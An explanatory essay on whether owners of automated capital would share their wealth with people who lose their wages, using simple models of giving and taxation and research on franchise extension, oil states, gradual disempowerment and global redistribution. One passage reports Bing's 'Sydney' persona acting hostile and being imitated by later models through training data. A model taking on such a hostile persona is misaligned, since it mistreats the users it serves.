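Some of the most likely future owners have promised to give away much of their wealth. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all of its co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of theirs. That is far above the usual rate of giving, but a pledge isn't legally binding, and this one doesn't commit the money to people without wages.

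A company can also limit its investors' profits in advance. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that was to go to its nonprofit arm. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests the plan may have been to use almost all the profits of a superhuman AI to pay the public a basic income, and calls this about as responsible as an AI company can be.

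At the end of 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to change this structure. The reorganisation it completed in October 2025 gave investors ordinary shares, with no cap, and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. A quarter of a very valuable company is still an extraordinary gift by present standards. But the original plan would have given the public nearly everything above the cap, and OpenAI abandoned it before it had made the profits.

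### How a little concern could become a large gift

The case for optimism is that someone with an enormous fortune doesn't need to be very generous to give away an enormous sum. Suppose an owner with wealth *W* gives away *G* to people who have nothing, and wants to maximise

ln(*W* − *G*) + *a* × ln(*G*)

As in the voting model, the logarithms make each doubling of a person's money worth the same to them. The weight *a* shows how much the owner cares about the recipients as a group, compared with themselves. The owner keeps giving until another dollar does as much good, by their own weights, as it would if they spent it on themselves. That happens when 1/(*W* − *G*) = *a*/*G*, so

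*G* = *W* × *a*/(1 + *a*)

The share given away is *a*/(1 + *a*), however large *W* is. An owner with an *a* of 0.01 cares a hundred times as much about themselves as about everyone they might help, and gives away just under 1 per cent, which is $9.9 million of a $1 billion fortune and $9.9 billion of a $1 trillion fortune. By the same formula, Soros's 76 per cent implies an *a* of about 3.2.

If the owner instead puts a weight of *a* = 0.01 on each recipient separately, the share of the fortune given away rises with the number of recipients *n*, to *na*/(1 + *na*). The owner gives away half the fortune with a hundred recipients and nearly all of it with a million. Billionaires already know of far more than a million poor people and mostly don't give this much, so a single weight on the whole group is more realistic.

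The result depends heavily on how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If it always keeps its full value, the owner maximises (*W* − *G*) + *aG*. Each dollar given lowers this sum by 1 and adds back only 0.01, so they give nothing, whether they own a million dollars or a trillion. The table shows how much an owner with the same *a* of 0.01 gives when an extra dollar loses value at different rates, assuming the same rate for the owner and the recipients.

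| Value of an extra dollar after a person's money doubles | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | nothing |
| 71% of what it was | 0.01% |
| 50% (the logarithmic case) | 1% |
| 25% | 9% |

The amount an owner gives may not grow with their wealth if extra money loses its value only for the recipients. An owner with wealth *W* who chooses a gift *G* to maximise (*W* − *G*) + *b* × ln(*G*) gives *b* dollars, however rich they become.

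The hundredth house is presumably worth less to its owner than the first, but few people with $100 billion want the money for houses. Some want to build companies or settle other planets, and such projects can absorb any amount of money without becoming less attractive. Others want to stay richer than rival billionaires, so giving money away works against that goal even if they have nothing left to buy. The dictator games fit the logarithmic case, but their stakes went no higher than $10,000.

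### Why many owners may give no more than one

The formula also assumes a single owner. If there are many, and each cares only about how well the recipients live, then each one's gift gives the others a reason to give less. With *m* equally rich owners who all have the same *a*, each gives

*W* × *a*/(*m* + *a*)

A single owner with $1 billion and an *a* of 0.01 gives $9.9 million. A thousand such owners give about $10,000 each, or $10 million in total, so the recipients get almost the same amount even though there is a thousand times as much wealth.

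Real donors give more than this, probably because they enjoy giving or feel responsible for doing their part. Still, the calculation shows how a tax could raise far more than charity from the same people, without any of them becoming kinder. If the thousand owners voted on a tax that bound all of them, each would choose a rate of *a*/(1 + *a*), or about 1 per cent, and the tax would raise $9.9 billion. Each owner would choose this rate because giving up $9.9 million would bring in the same amount from each of the other 999.

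### What 1 per cent would buy

One per cent of the wealth of the 400 richest Americans is about $81 billion, enough for a single payment of about $10 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Giving everyone $500,000 would take $4,100 trillion. For 1 per cent of their wealth to cover that, the 400 would need $410,000 trillion, about 51,000 times what they own now. Their wealth would pass that level after sixteen doublings, which would multiply it by 65,536.

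An income of $25,000 a year, the yield on $500,000 invested at 5 per cent, would end poverty everywhere if prices stayed the same. An Astral Codex Ten post considers a future like this, in which even a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity lets the poor live in luxury, but it links to what it calls a strong objection.

Wealth would reach 51,000 times today's level after about 16 doublings. Smaller payments would require fewer, with about seven being enough to give everyone $1,000. The time each doubling takes matters most.

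| Growth in wealth a year | Time for 16 doublings | Gift per person after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 164 years | $19 |
| 21%, as last year | 58 years | $66 |
| 50% | 27 years | $570 |
| 100% | 16 years | about $10,000 |

If wealth doubled every three months, 16 doublings would take four years. No known economy has grown nearly that fast, but none has had machines that can build more machines without human help. The last year's 21 per cent is a poor guide to long-run growth, because share prices can rise much faster than production, and can also fall.

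Barnett and colleagues rely on taxes instead, and their figure of more than $150,000 a year for each US adult requires the economy to grow only tenfold. Paying that to about 270 million adults would cost $40 trillion a year. The US economy now produces a little over $30 trillion, so the payments would take about 13 per cent of an economy ten times as large, less than the 19.8 per cent that the country already devotes to public social spending.

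So the estimate is plausible as a share of output, but the payments would leave little for the rest of the federal government. Federal revenue would rise from about $5 trillion to about $50 trillion, and the payments would take four-fifths of it, so other spending could not grow nearly as fast as the economy. If Social Security, which now pays out about $1.6 trillion a year, only grew tenfold with the economy, it would provide about $60,000 per adult, which is still enough to live on at today's prices.

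Charity would provide much less with the same growth. The ultra-wealthy currently donate about $400 a year per American adult, so a tenfold increase would bring that to about $4,000.

### If machines compete for land and energy

These sums assume that a future dollar will buy what a dollar buys now. Full automation should make manufactured goods and most services much cheaper, but it can't produce more land, and machines need land and energy too. Astral Codex Ten predicts that anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, will rise enormously in value if the population grows and spreads into space. This would benefit landowners at the expense of people who need to rent land.

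Suppose people spend a fraction *h* of their money on things whose prices rise in step with the owners' wealth, while other prices stay the same. If people can adjust what they buy so that *h* never changes, the cost of living is multiplied by 2ʰ each time the owners' wealth doubles. Giving everyone the equivalent of $500,000 then takes 16/(1 − *h*) doublings. If *h* is a fifth, that is 20 doublings instead of 16, which is a tolerable delay, but if *h* is a half, it is 32.

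The outlook is much worse if people can't adjust. Everyone needs a minimum amount of food and somewhere to sleep, however cheap entertainment becomes. If the price of farmland rose exactly as fast as the owners' wealth, 1 per cent of that wealth would never buy more farmland than it does today, about $10 worth for each person, even if the owners became thousands of times richer.

This extreme case may never happen. Trammell doubts that the very rich would bid for ordinary houses, and machines might make food without farmland or get their energy from space. Governments could also reserve land for housing and farming, which would protect people more directly than giving them money to outbid data centres for it. But as long as the extreme case is possible, growth in the owners' fortunes does not guarantee that a fixed share of those fortunes would keep people alive.

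### The years before everyone is rich

Gifts that would be ample after 16 doublings would be of little use before the first. At the start, 1 per cent of the 400 richest Americans' wealth would give each American adult a single payment of $300. Someone who has $600 in savings and loses their job can't wait four years, let alone 27, for larger gifts.

The logarithmic formula also predicts little help for people who have lost only part of their income. If the recipients already have *y* in total, the owner gives (*aW* − *y*)/(1 + *a*), or nothing if *y* is larger than *aW*. If *a* is 0.01, the owner gives only when the fortune is more than a hundred times what the recipients already have. Owners with this little concern may therefore give nothing while wages are falling but haven't disappeared.

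High returns could lead even generous owners to delay giving. At 50 per cent a year, money that could support one person now could support 11 people in six years. A donor who wants to help as many people as possible might therefore keep investing, which would do nothing for the person who needs help now.

Delay is already common in philanthropy. The estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025, seven years after his death, according to Fortune. Bequests made up about a tenth of American giving that year. If better medicine let owners live much longer, they might leave their money even later.

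Need can also rise while funding falls. Collins and colleagues cite surveys by the Center for Effective Philanthropy in which 69 per cent of American nonprofits reported cuts in public or private funding in 2025, and 73 per cent of nonprofit leaders reported more demand for their services in 2026. Donors did not make up the shortfall, but because some of the cuts came from the government, they are not evidence that donors became less generous.

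### Comfortable, but far behind

If owners gave away 1 per cent and kept the rest, people without wages could become rich by today's standards and still fall further behind in absolute terms every year. Some might mind being behind even if they had everything they needed, and people without wages would lose whenever they competed with the owners for something scarce, such as a house by the sea. Astral Codex Ten expresses little worry about this, since in a world of plenty the rich might own more prestigious objects, and people might rarely meet anyone much richer than themselves.

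Equal payments would not keep the recipients equal either. In the post's example, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000, and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saves half has $25 million by the second year, while a neighbour who spends everything has only the next $50,000 payment. People who received their payments during the fastest growth could end up far richer than anyone born later. This matters little if the aim is to keep people out of poverty, but even generous payments would not create a society in which nobody's position depends on their date of birth.

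### Living on gifts

People who live on charity depend on what donors want as well as how much they give. Collins and colleagues argue that the biggest American donors prefer to fund intermediaries instead of supporting people directly, and are wary of offending the president. Collins and colleagues are campaigning for reform and describe philanthropy at its worst, but even a kinder donor could stop paying, attach conditions or die. If MacKenzie Scott alone had stopped giving in 2025, total megagifts would have fallen by a third.

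If owners gave away capital instead of income, redistribution would need only a brief period of goodwill, rather than concern that lasts for generations. Someone who receives $500,000 in shares doesn't need the donor to remain generous, whereas someone who receives $25,000 a year does. But owners would have to give up the shares and their votes for good, and nothing in the present habits of the very rich suggests that many would do that for strangers. A single gift would also leave out anyone born afterwards, unless their parents saved something for them.

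## Would redistribution last if workers lost their bargaining power?

Gifts last only as long as donors are willing to give, and taxes may be less secure than their long history suggests. Some economists think the rich first accepted large-scale redistribution out of fear. If they are right, concern for others has never had to sustain redistribution on its own, and the growth of the welfare state doesn't show that concern alone could do so.

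### Why elites gave poor people the vote

In the 19th century, the rich men who controlled Western governments gave poorer men the vote, although they could expect those voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. They attribute the fall partly to redistribution and partly to a growing share of skilled workers.

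Giving poor people the vote made a frightened elite's promise of future transfers believable, because the vote is harder to withdraw than handouts. If the elite had only handed out money, it could have stopped paying once the danger passed, since poor people are not always organised enough to rebel.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. Mean income is 100, and 90 per cent of people are poor and earn 50 each. The highest workable tax is 40 per cent, because above that people would move their resources into work at home that the state can't tax. Taxing at that rate and sharing the revenue equally raises a poor person's income from 50 to 70. In most years a revolution would destroy everything. In a threatening year it would destroy only 46 per cent of output, and the poor would share the rest, getting 60 each from then on. People value income a year from now 10 per cent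 less than income today.

| What poor people could get in a threatening year | Value, as a steady yearly income |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the elite | 50 |
| Transfers in threatening years only, if these are 1 in 10 | 54 |
| Transfers in threatening years only, if these are 6 in 10 | 63 |
| The vote, and so transfers every year | 70 |
| A revolution | 60 |

To prevent a revolution, the elite have to offer at least 60. If the poor can threaten revolution only in rare years, money isn't enough, because they know it will soon stop, so the elite have to give them the vote. If the poor can threaten revolution in more than about 44 per cent of years, the elite can keep the vote to themselves and pay the poor in those years. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state instead of extending the vote. They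 later corrected the proposition behind these thresholds, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, so the 44 per cent is only a rough illustration.

Nobody in this model cares about anyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a change in the elite's values, which they call the Enlightenment view, probably played some part in extending the vote, especially to women. But they think fear of revolution was the main reason poor men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The events of 1848 fit this explanation. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But revolutions can spread ideas as well as fear, so the timing doesn't rule out a change in values.

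In this model, full automation would make a revolution more attractive to poor people, because their earnings would fall from 50 to almost nothing and even a share of a ruined economy is better than no income. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolution succeeds and that the elite never take back the vote. If robotic soldiers made success very unlikely, the elite would not need to offer money or votes, and they might be able to ignore the votes people already had.

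### What automation does to the calculation

The elite's choice can include concern as well as fear. They will go on paying for transfers if

*T* < *pL* + *V*

where *T* is what the transfers cost them, *p* is how much the transfers reduce the chance of serious strikes or unrest, *L* is what they would lose if these happened, and *V* is what other people's welfare is worth to them. In a democracy the owners of capital don't approve each payment, but they face a similar choice about whether to obey the government that taxes them or to spend their money on getting around it.

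Automation shrinks *pL*, because owners lose nothing when people whose work nobody needs go on strike, and machines can put down a revolt. If automation had no other effect, transfers would end unless *V* was already larger than *T*. But automation may also make the owners much richer, and *V* may grow with their income. The next table again uses invented numbers, and assumes the owners would give up 2 per cent of their income to keep others out of poverty.

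| | Owners' income | *T* | *pL* | *V* | Do they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people have jobs | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| Many people have lost their jobs | 200 | 20 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Machines do everything, after much growth | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 40 | Yes |

The danger is greatest in the middle row, where people have lost their bargaining power but the owners are not yet rich enough for weak concern to keep them paying. Transfers that stop then may not start again, because the owners may have changed the laws or found reasons to think the payments were a mistake. The result in the last row also depends on *V* rising in proportion to income, as in the logarithmic formula for gifts. If *V* stayed at 2, the owners would never pay again, however rich they became.

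### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine, applies this worry to AI, which it compares to oil. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One reason is that a government funded by oil has little to gain from schools and hospitals, since it doesn't need productive taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect that governments and companies that get their income from AI will likewise have little to gain from investing in people.

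They say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. They reject the idea that organisations do it "out of the goodness of their heart", which sets *V* to zero in the inequality above. They mostly assume this rather than show it. The support that rich countries give to people disabled since birth suggests that *V* is not zero, though it could still be too small to sustain redistribution.

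Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue for signs that the curse is taking hold. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They think AI could be worse than oil because it won't run out, so governments would have no long-term reason to develop other industries. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, whom even an oil-rich dictator has to keep reasonably happy.

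In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument, which doesn't require anyone to seize power or even want it. They argue that people keep society working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because economies and governments can't function without them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and pay is about 60 per cent, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underestimate this second source of influence because no society has ever been without it.

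Competition would then push people out of their jobs step by step. A company that insisted on human managers would lose to one that didn't, and a country with a human army would fall behind rivals that automated theirs. Each step might look sensible, and people might live well on transfers for a while.

But Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could make the problem worse. Citizens have some influence over a government that depends on their taxes. If they depended on government payments instead, the state could easily discourage protest by threatening to stop their only income, so generous transfers could themselves reduce *pL*.

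*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they tend to assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. The demand for strict rules when jobs disappear suggests that widespread job losses could lead voters to slow AI down while their votes still counted.

### Could people stop caring?

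So far *V* has stayed the same or grown, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason it could shrink. They treat beliefs and customs as spreading by being copied, a little like genes. Many spread because they helped the communities that held them. Others were harmful, but the harm was limited because a community that ruined itself lost out to its neighbours, and its beliefs disappeared with it.

On this view, the belief that nobody should starve may have spread partly because well-fed, educated populations made countries strong. With full automation, a country could neglect its population without becoming weaker. AI systems would also write and recommend much of what people read and watch, which would favour ideas that spread easily through these systems, whether or not they benefit anyone.

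Kulveit and colleagues come closest to an example with Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, though it did little harm and isn't evidence about whether people will become less generous.

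Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still shape culture as consumers. If they have money, AI systems will produce what they want, and people will copy those who are visibly doing well rather than those harmed by bad ideas. This seems right for ideas that hurt the people who hold them. The poor would get less protection, because believing that machine owners owe nothing to anyone would not harm the owners. If the owners also had the most money to spend on culture, that belief might spread.

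### Who would still be in control?

Davidson's main objection is that some people would keep their power. Income would go to the people who own the machines, and even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax these heavily. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though AI systems do what their owners intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly aligned AI.

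This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would be in charge, but it gives little reassurance to people without wages. Davidson accepts that governments may lose their reasons to look after citizens, leaving a small number of owners, executives and officials in control. If so, those few people could still pay for transfers, but redistribution would depend almost entirely on whether they wanted to.

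Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some leverage even if production no longer needed them, because AI may give more people the power to cause destruction. They give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. That would be a crime today, but they see this as a political fact that could change. They want people to have enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this leverage to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to get from the gym.

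This would raise *pL* again in the inequality, but the power to destroy is a poor substitute for a strike. A strike stops when the employer pays, and it requires many people to agree, so it works mainly for causes with wide support. A virus would kill poor people too, and one angry person could release it. A government facing such threats might well decide that watching everyone is cheaper than paying them. A safer version, which is one of the proposals below, would let citizens shut down some machines without hurting anybody.

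### Cooperation among the owners

Transfers might last even if the recipients had no leverage. In the "philanthropic equilibrium" that Trammell and Ho describe, the owners keep the transfers going by refusing to deal with anyone who stops paying.

A small calculation shows both why this could work and why it is fragile. Suppose each owner gains *g* a year from dealing with the others, has to pay *t* a year to people without wages, and values next year's money at a fraction *d* of this year's. An owner who always pays gets *g* − *t* every year, which is worth (*g* − *t*)/(1 − *d*) in total. An owner who cheats keeps the whole of *g* this year and gets nothing afterwards. Paying is better as long as

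*t* ≤ *d* × *g*

If *d* is 0.9, the threat of exclusion can make even completely selfish owners give away up to 90 per cent of what they gain from one another.

But the condition also holds if *t* is zero. The owners could just as well punish people only for failing to pay their business debts and give the poor nothing, which would make every owner richer. The renegotiation that Trammell and Ho warn about could be a single meeting at which the owners agreed to stop the payments.

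Tax enforcement has a similar weakness, because it works just as well for taxes that fund no transfers. Still, concern could have more influence among owners who depend on one another than it does in private giving. If some owners cared about the poor and refused to deal with anyone who stopped paying, they could hold selfish owners to the agreement.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their revenue from sources that need few workers. If the intelligence curse argument is right, we would expect these governments to neglect their people unless something forces them not to.

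Oman and Equatorial Guinea are the clearest comparison. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s and then tested their explanation on countries around the world. They conclude that rulers of oil states pay for welfare when movements seeking to overthrow them become a serious threat.

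Saudi Arabia is another example. In February and March 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah announced more than $100 billion of new spending. Concern for his people's welfare would not explain why he did it in those months.

But payments that governments make in response to a threat may not last. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes research by Jim Krane showing that several Gulf governments cut energy subsidies and raised taxes. Scholars had long assumed that Gulf rulers could do neither, because citizens accepted autocratic rule in exchange for subsidies and low taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to make it easier to withdraw such benefits, since a government that can detect every plot and send drones against the plotters has less need to buy people off.

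Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. An elite that wanted peace at the lowest price could therefore pay too little and trigger conflict, but this is a reason for generosity only while conflict is still possible.

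Norway is the best case for optimism. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and pays for public services. Norway shared this money without being forced to by rebels. But it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already fairly democratic.

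The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Drago and Laine use as a warning, is a less informative example. It has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground and produce no income until they are mined, and decades of war explain much of the poverty.

The fear-based account fits autocracies well and Norway less well. Rich democracies facing automation are closer to Norway in the way that probably matters most, since they too would have working elections before the money arrived. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more relevant comparison for the about 87 per cent of the world's people who don't live in liberal democracies.

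### What made governments tax the rich?

Votes alone have not usually produced very high taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage traced income and inheritance taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. Neither extending the vote nor high inequality reliably led to high top rates. The big increases came with the two world wars, in countries that raised mass armies. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and reached 94 per cent in 1944.

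Scheve and Stasavage explain this in terms of fairness. The government was forcing ordinary men to risk their lives while many owners of capital stayed at home and profited from the war. Supporters of high taxes said that if the state could conscript labour, it should conscript wealth too. On this account, people accept heavy taxes on the rich when the taxes make up for an unfair advantage the state has given the rich, but inequality alone doesn't persuade enough people.

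This history supports both sides. Appeals to fairness evidently moved people, which a theory based only on fear would not predict. But governments also needed millions of soldiers, so ordinary people had unusual bargaining power just when the fairness argument was strongest. Scheve and Stasavage doubted that such taxes would return, partly because modern armies need fewer soldiers, and robotic armies would need fewer still.

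Automation might provide a new argument of this kind. If governments had subsidised the AI companies, or let them train their models on everyone's work without paying, voters could say that the state had favoured the owners and now had to put it right. This would probably persuade more people than citing inequality statistics. But the argument would weaken with time, much as the memory of the wars has.

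### Whose wishes do governments follow?

Workers would have little political influence left to lose if governments already ignored everyone except the rich. In 2014, Gilens and Page tested whether the American government does this by comparing Americans' survey answers on 1,779 proposed policies with what the government did afterwards. According to Preuss and colleagues' summary, a policy was much more likely to be adopted when it had more support from business groups and the richest tenth of Americans, but its chances had no relation to what the average American wanted.

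Critics replied that the rich and the middle usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the policies. In those cases the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, which is only a small advantage. Studies of Germany, the Netherlands and Norway also found that governments respond more to the well-off, although in Norway policy followed the wishes of people with low incomes too.

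None of these studies is specifically about redistribution, where rich and poor have the clearest reason to disagree. In *Whose Preferences Matter for Redistribution?*, Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2025) compared 93 countries. They ranked survey respondents in each country by income, education and social class, and tested how well the views of the bottom, middle and top 5 per cent predicted how much taxes and transfers reduced inequality.

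| Whose views | Share of the differences between countries that they account for |
|---|---|
| Bottom 5% | 30% |
| Middle 5% | 15% |
| Top 5% | 2% |

Once the bottom group's views were taken into account, the other two groups' views didn't help to predict more redistribution. Of 140 leading economists who guessed the result in advance, only 18 per cent chose the bottom group.

The study can't show that governments listen to the poor, because something else about a country could affect both its policies and what poor people say in surveys. The top 5 per cent are also not very rich, and few of them could own a large share of the machines. In an earlier version of the study, only 35 per cent of the bottom group had a job, compared with 70 per cent of the top group, and people at the top were more likely to strike and demonstrate. So if the poor do influence redistribution, it is probably not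 because employers need them.

The link was about as strong in dictatorships as in democracies. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that autocrats may respond to the poor because they need to limit dissent. If so, automated policing would weaken the link. The researchers think the most likely explanation overall is that poor people care more about this issue than anyone else does, so politicians give them more of what they want. That responsiveness could survive full automation as long as politicians still had to win votes.

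### Fixing a share in advance

The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model make their promise of redistribution believable by giving away something they can't easily take back. Governments could likewise give people income that is hard to take away, while most people still have jobs and votes and while both self-interest and concern for others still favour redistribution.

People could be given a share of the machines instead of a yearly payment from those who own them. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund or an individual shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves, whereas a tax only reaches companies that stay. This difference would matter more under full automation. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the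 investor's capital after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, but after no more than a year at a 100 per cent return. Full automation would therefore strengthen the owners' threat to leave while removing the workers' threat to strike.

Ownership also makes redistribution harder to end. A parliament can shrink a basic income by leaving it out of a budget or letting inflation erode it. To take away people's shares, it would have to break the same property laws that protect the rich. This adds a term to the right-hand side of the inequality for the losses from breaking the rules, and unlike *pL*, that term doesn't depend on anyone's ability to work. People might sell their shares and end up with nothing, so Trammell and Ho suggest that governments could restrict sales. Children born later would need shares too, and Trammell and Patel propose a "baby bonus" alongside heavy taxes on large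 inheritances.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an earlier essay on the same worry, objects that shares are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the machines. It proposes giving everyone part of a cryptographic key, so that nobody could command the AI systems without the consent of many others. Trammell and Ho discuss a similar idea, in which each citizen owns some equipment with a switch that can turn it off. Either scheme would give people a power much like that of striking. Both would be hard to build safely, because they should let a few million people acting together halt a country without letting any one person do so, and Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks if the switches are badly designed.

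Constitutional rights are a simpler safeguard, but how well they work depends on what they cover. Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays its residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but lets politicians set the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half.

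## Does the concern reach people in other countries?

Alaska pays its dividend only to people who live in Alaska, and a public fund or constitutional right usually protects only the people of one country. If the machines belong mostly to Americans, a Nigerian who loses her wages can't vote for a tax on the owners and has no work to withhold from them. Redistribution to her would therefore depend almost entirely on concern for other people.

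### Why poor countries could stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have many workers who produce little because they lack equipment, so importing machines and know-how quickly makes those workers more productive. Once machines can replace workers, having many workers is no longer an advantage. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with.

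Some countries might even become poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, point out that many developing countries depend on exporting labour-intensive goods and natural resources, and that AI could reduce demand for both. If new technology halved the share of world output that a mineral exporter earns, the country would lose income unless world output at least doubled. Much of the profit would go to "superstar" firms that serve the whole world from a few powerful countries. Korinek and Stiglitz think China could be among the winners.

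Owning natural resources would help poor countries only a little. Trammell and Patel put the income from all natural resources at about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Robot factories could move to poor countries more easily than today's factories, since they wouldn't need skilled workers. But a foreign-owned factory that employs nobody brings in little except tax, and countries competing for factories would keep that tax low.

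Within a country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz note that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make international redistribution more valuable than it is today, but call the hope of it "even more utopian".

### How concern falls with distance

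The economist Benjamin Enke and his co-authors measure what they call moral universalism, the extent to which people treat strangers as well as they treat members of their own groups. Participants split a hypothetical $100 between a stranger and an equally well-off person who is closer to them in some way, such as a neighbour or a fellow citizen. A complete universalist always splits the money equally. The measure captures whom people favour rather than how generous they are, so someone who gives little to anyone can still be a universalist.

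Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann found that American universalists gave less money to local causes and more to global ones than other people did. In later surveys in several Western countries, universalists were more supportive of foreign aid and welfare, and less supportive of spending on the military and border control.

Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in 11 rich countries with a simpler question. He asked which group they defend when they vote. About 45 per cent chose all humans, or all humans and animals, while 32 per cent chose their fellow citizens. People's answers predicted their views on global policies better than their income, country or even party did.

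A small experiment with real money also gives some reason for optimism. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, entered Americans and Europeans in a $100 lottery and asked how much they would donate if they won. On average, people were as willing to give to poor Africans as to poor people in their own country. The exceptions were Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or hadn't voted. But only one participant won the prize, so promising to donate cost almost nothing on average.

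### Ethnic division and the welfare state

Concern can also stop at group boundaries within a country. In 2001, Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote asked why the United States has a smaller welfare state than European countries. They compared countries using an index of racial division, which is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups:

*F* = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

Each *s* is one group's share of the population. A country split 90 to 10 between two groups has an *F* of 0.18, and one split 50 to 50 has an *F* of 0.5. More divided countries tended to spend less on welfare. Within the United States, states with a larger share of black residents paid lower benefits to poor families. Alesina and Glaeser later attributed about half of the gap in welfare spending between the United States and Europe to ethnic division and most of the rest to political institutions.

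Comparisons between countries can't establish the cause, because divided countries differ in many other ways. Experiments are more convincing. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva surveyed people in six rich countries and asked some of them about immigrants before asking about redistribution. This made them less supportive of redistribution.

However, division doesn't always reduce support. Brady and Finnigan compared 17 rich democracies and found little evidence that people favoured less social spending where more residents were immigrants. Canada has combined high immigration with a fairly generous welfare state. Baldwin and Huber found that income gaps between ethnic groups predicted poor public services better than the number and size of the groups did. If they are right, ethnic difference matters less than whether one group would be paying for another. Support for redistribution between countries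 would then be harder to win, because income per person in rich countries is already about 68 times that in low-income countries at market exchange rates, according to Fabre.

### What people say they would accept

Most people in rich countries nevertheless say they would share money with poorer ones. The table gives results from Fabre's survey. He leaves out "indifferent" answers, which some questions allowed.

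| Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|
| A 2% tax on billionaires' wealth | 81% |
| A 2% tax on wealth over $1 million, with 30% of the revenue for low-income countries, if all other countries join | 74% |
| The same tax, if only some countries join | 68% |
| An extra income tax on the world's richest 3%, to reduce poverty in poorer countries | 64% |

The last proposal would redistribute 5 per cent of the world's income. Its tax rates start at 15 per cent on income above $80,000 a year and rise to 45 per cent above $1 million, which means many people in rich countries would pay something. Fabre also let participants use sliders to design their own redistribution of world income. Nearly half chose a redistribution that would make them poorer, and fewer than a tenth chose one that would make them richer.

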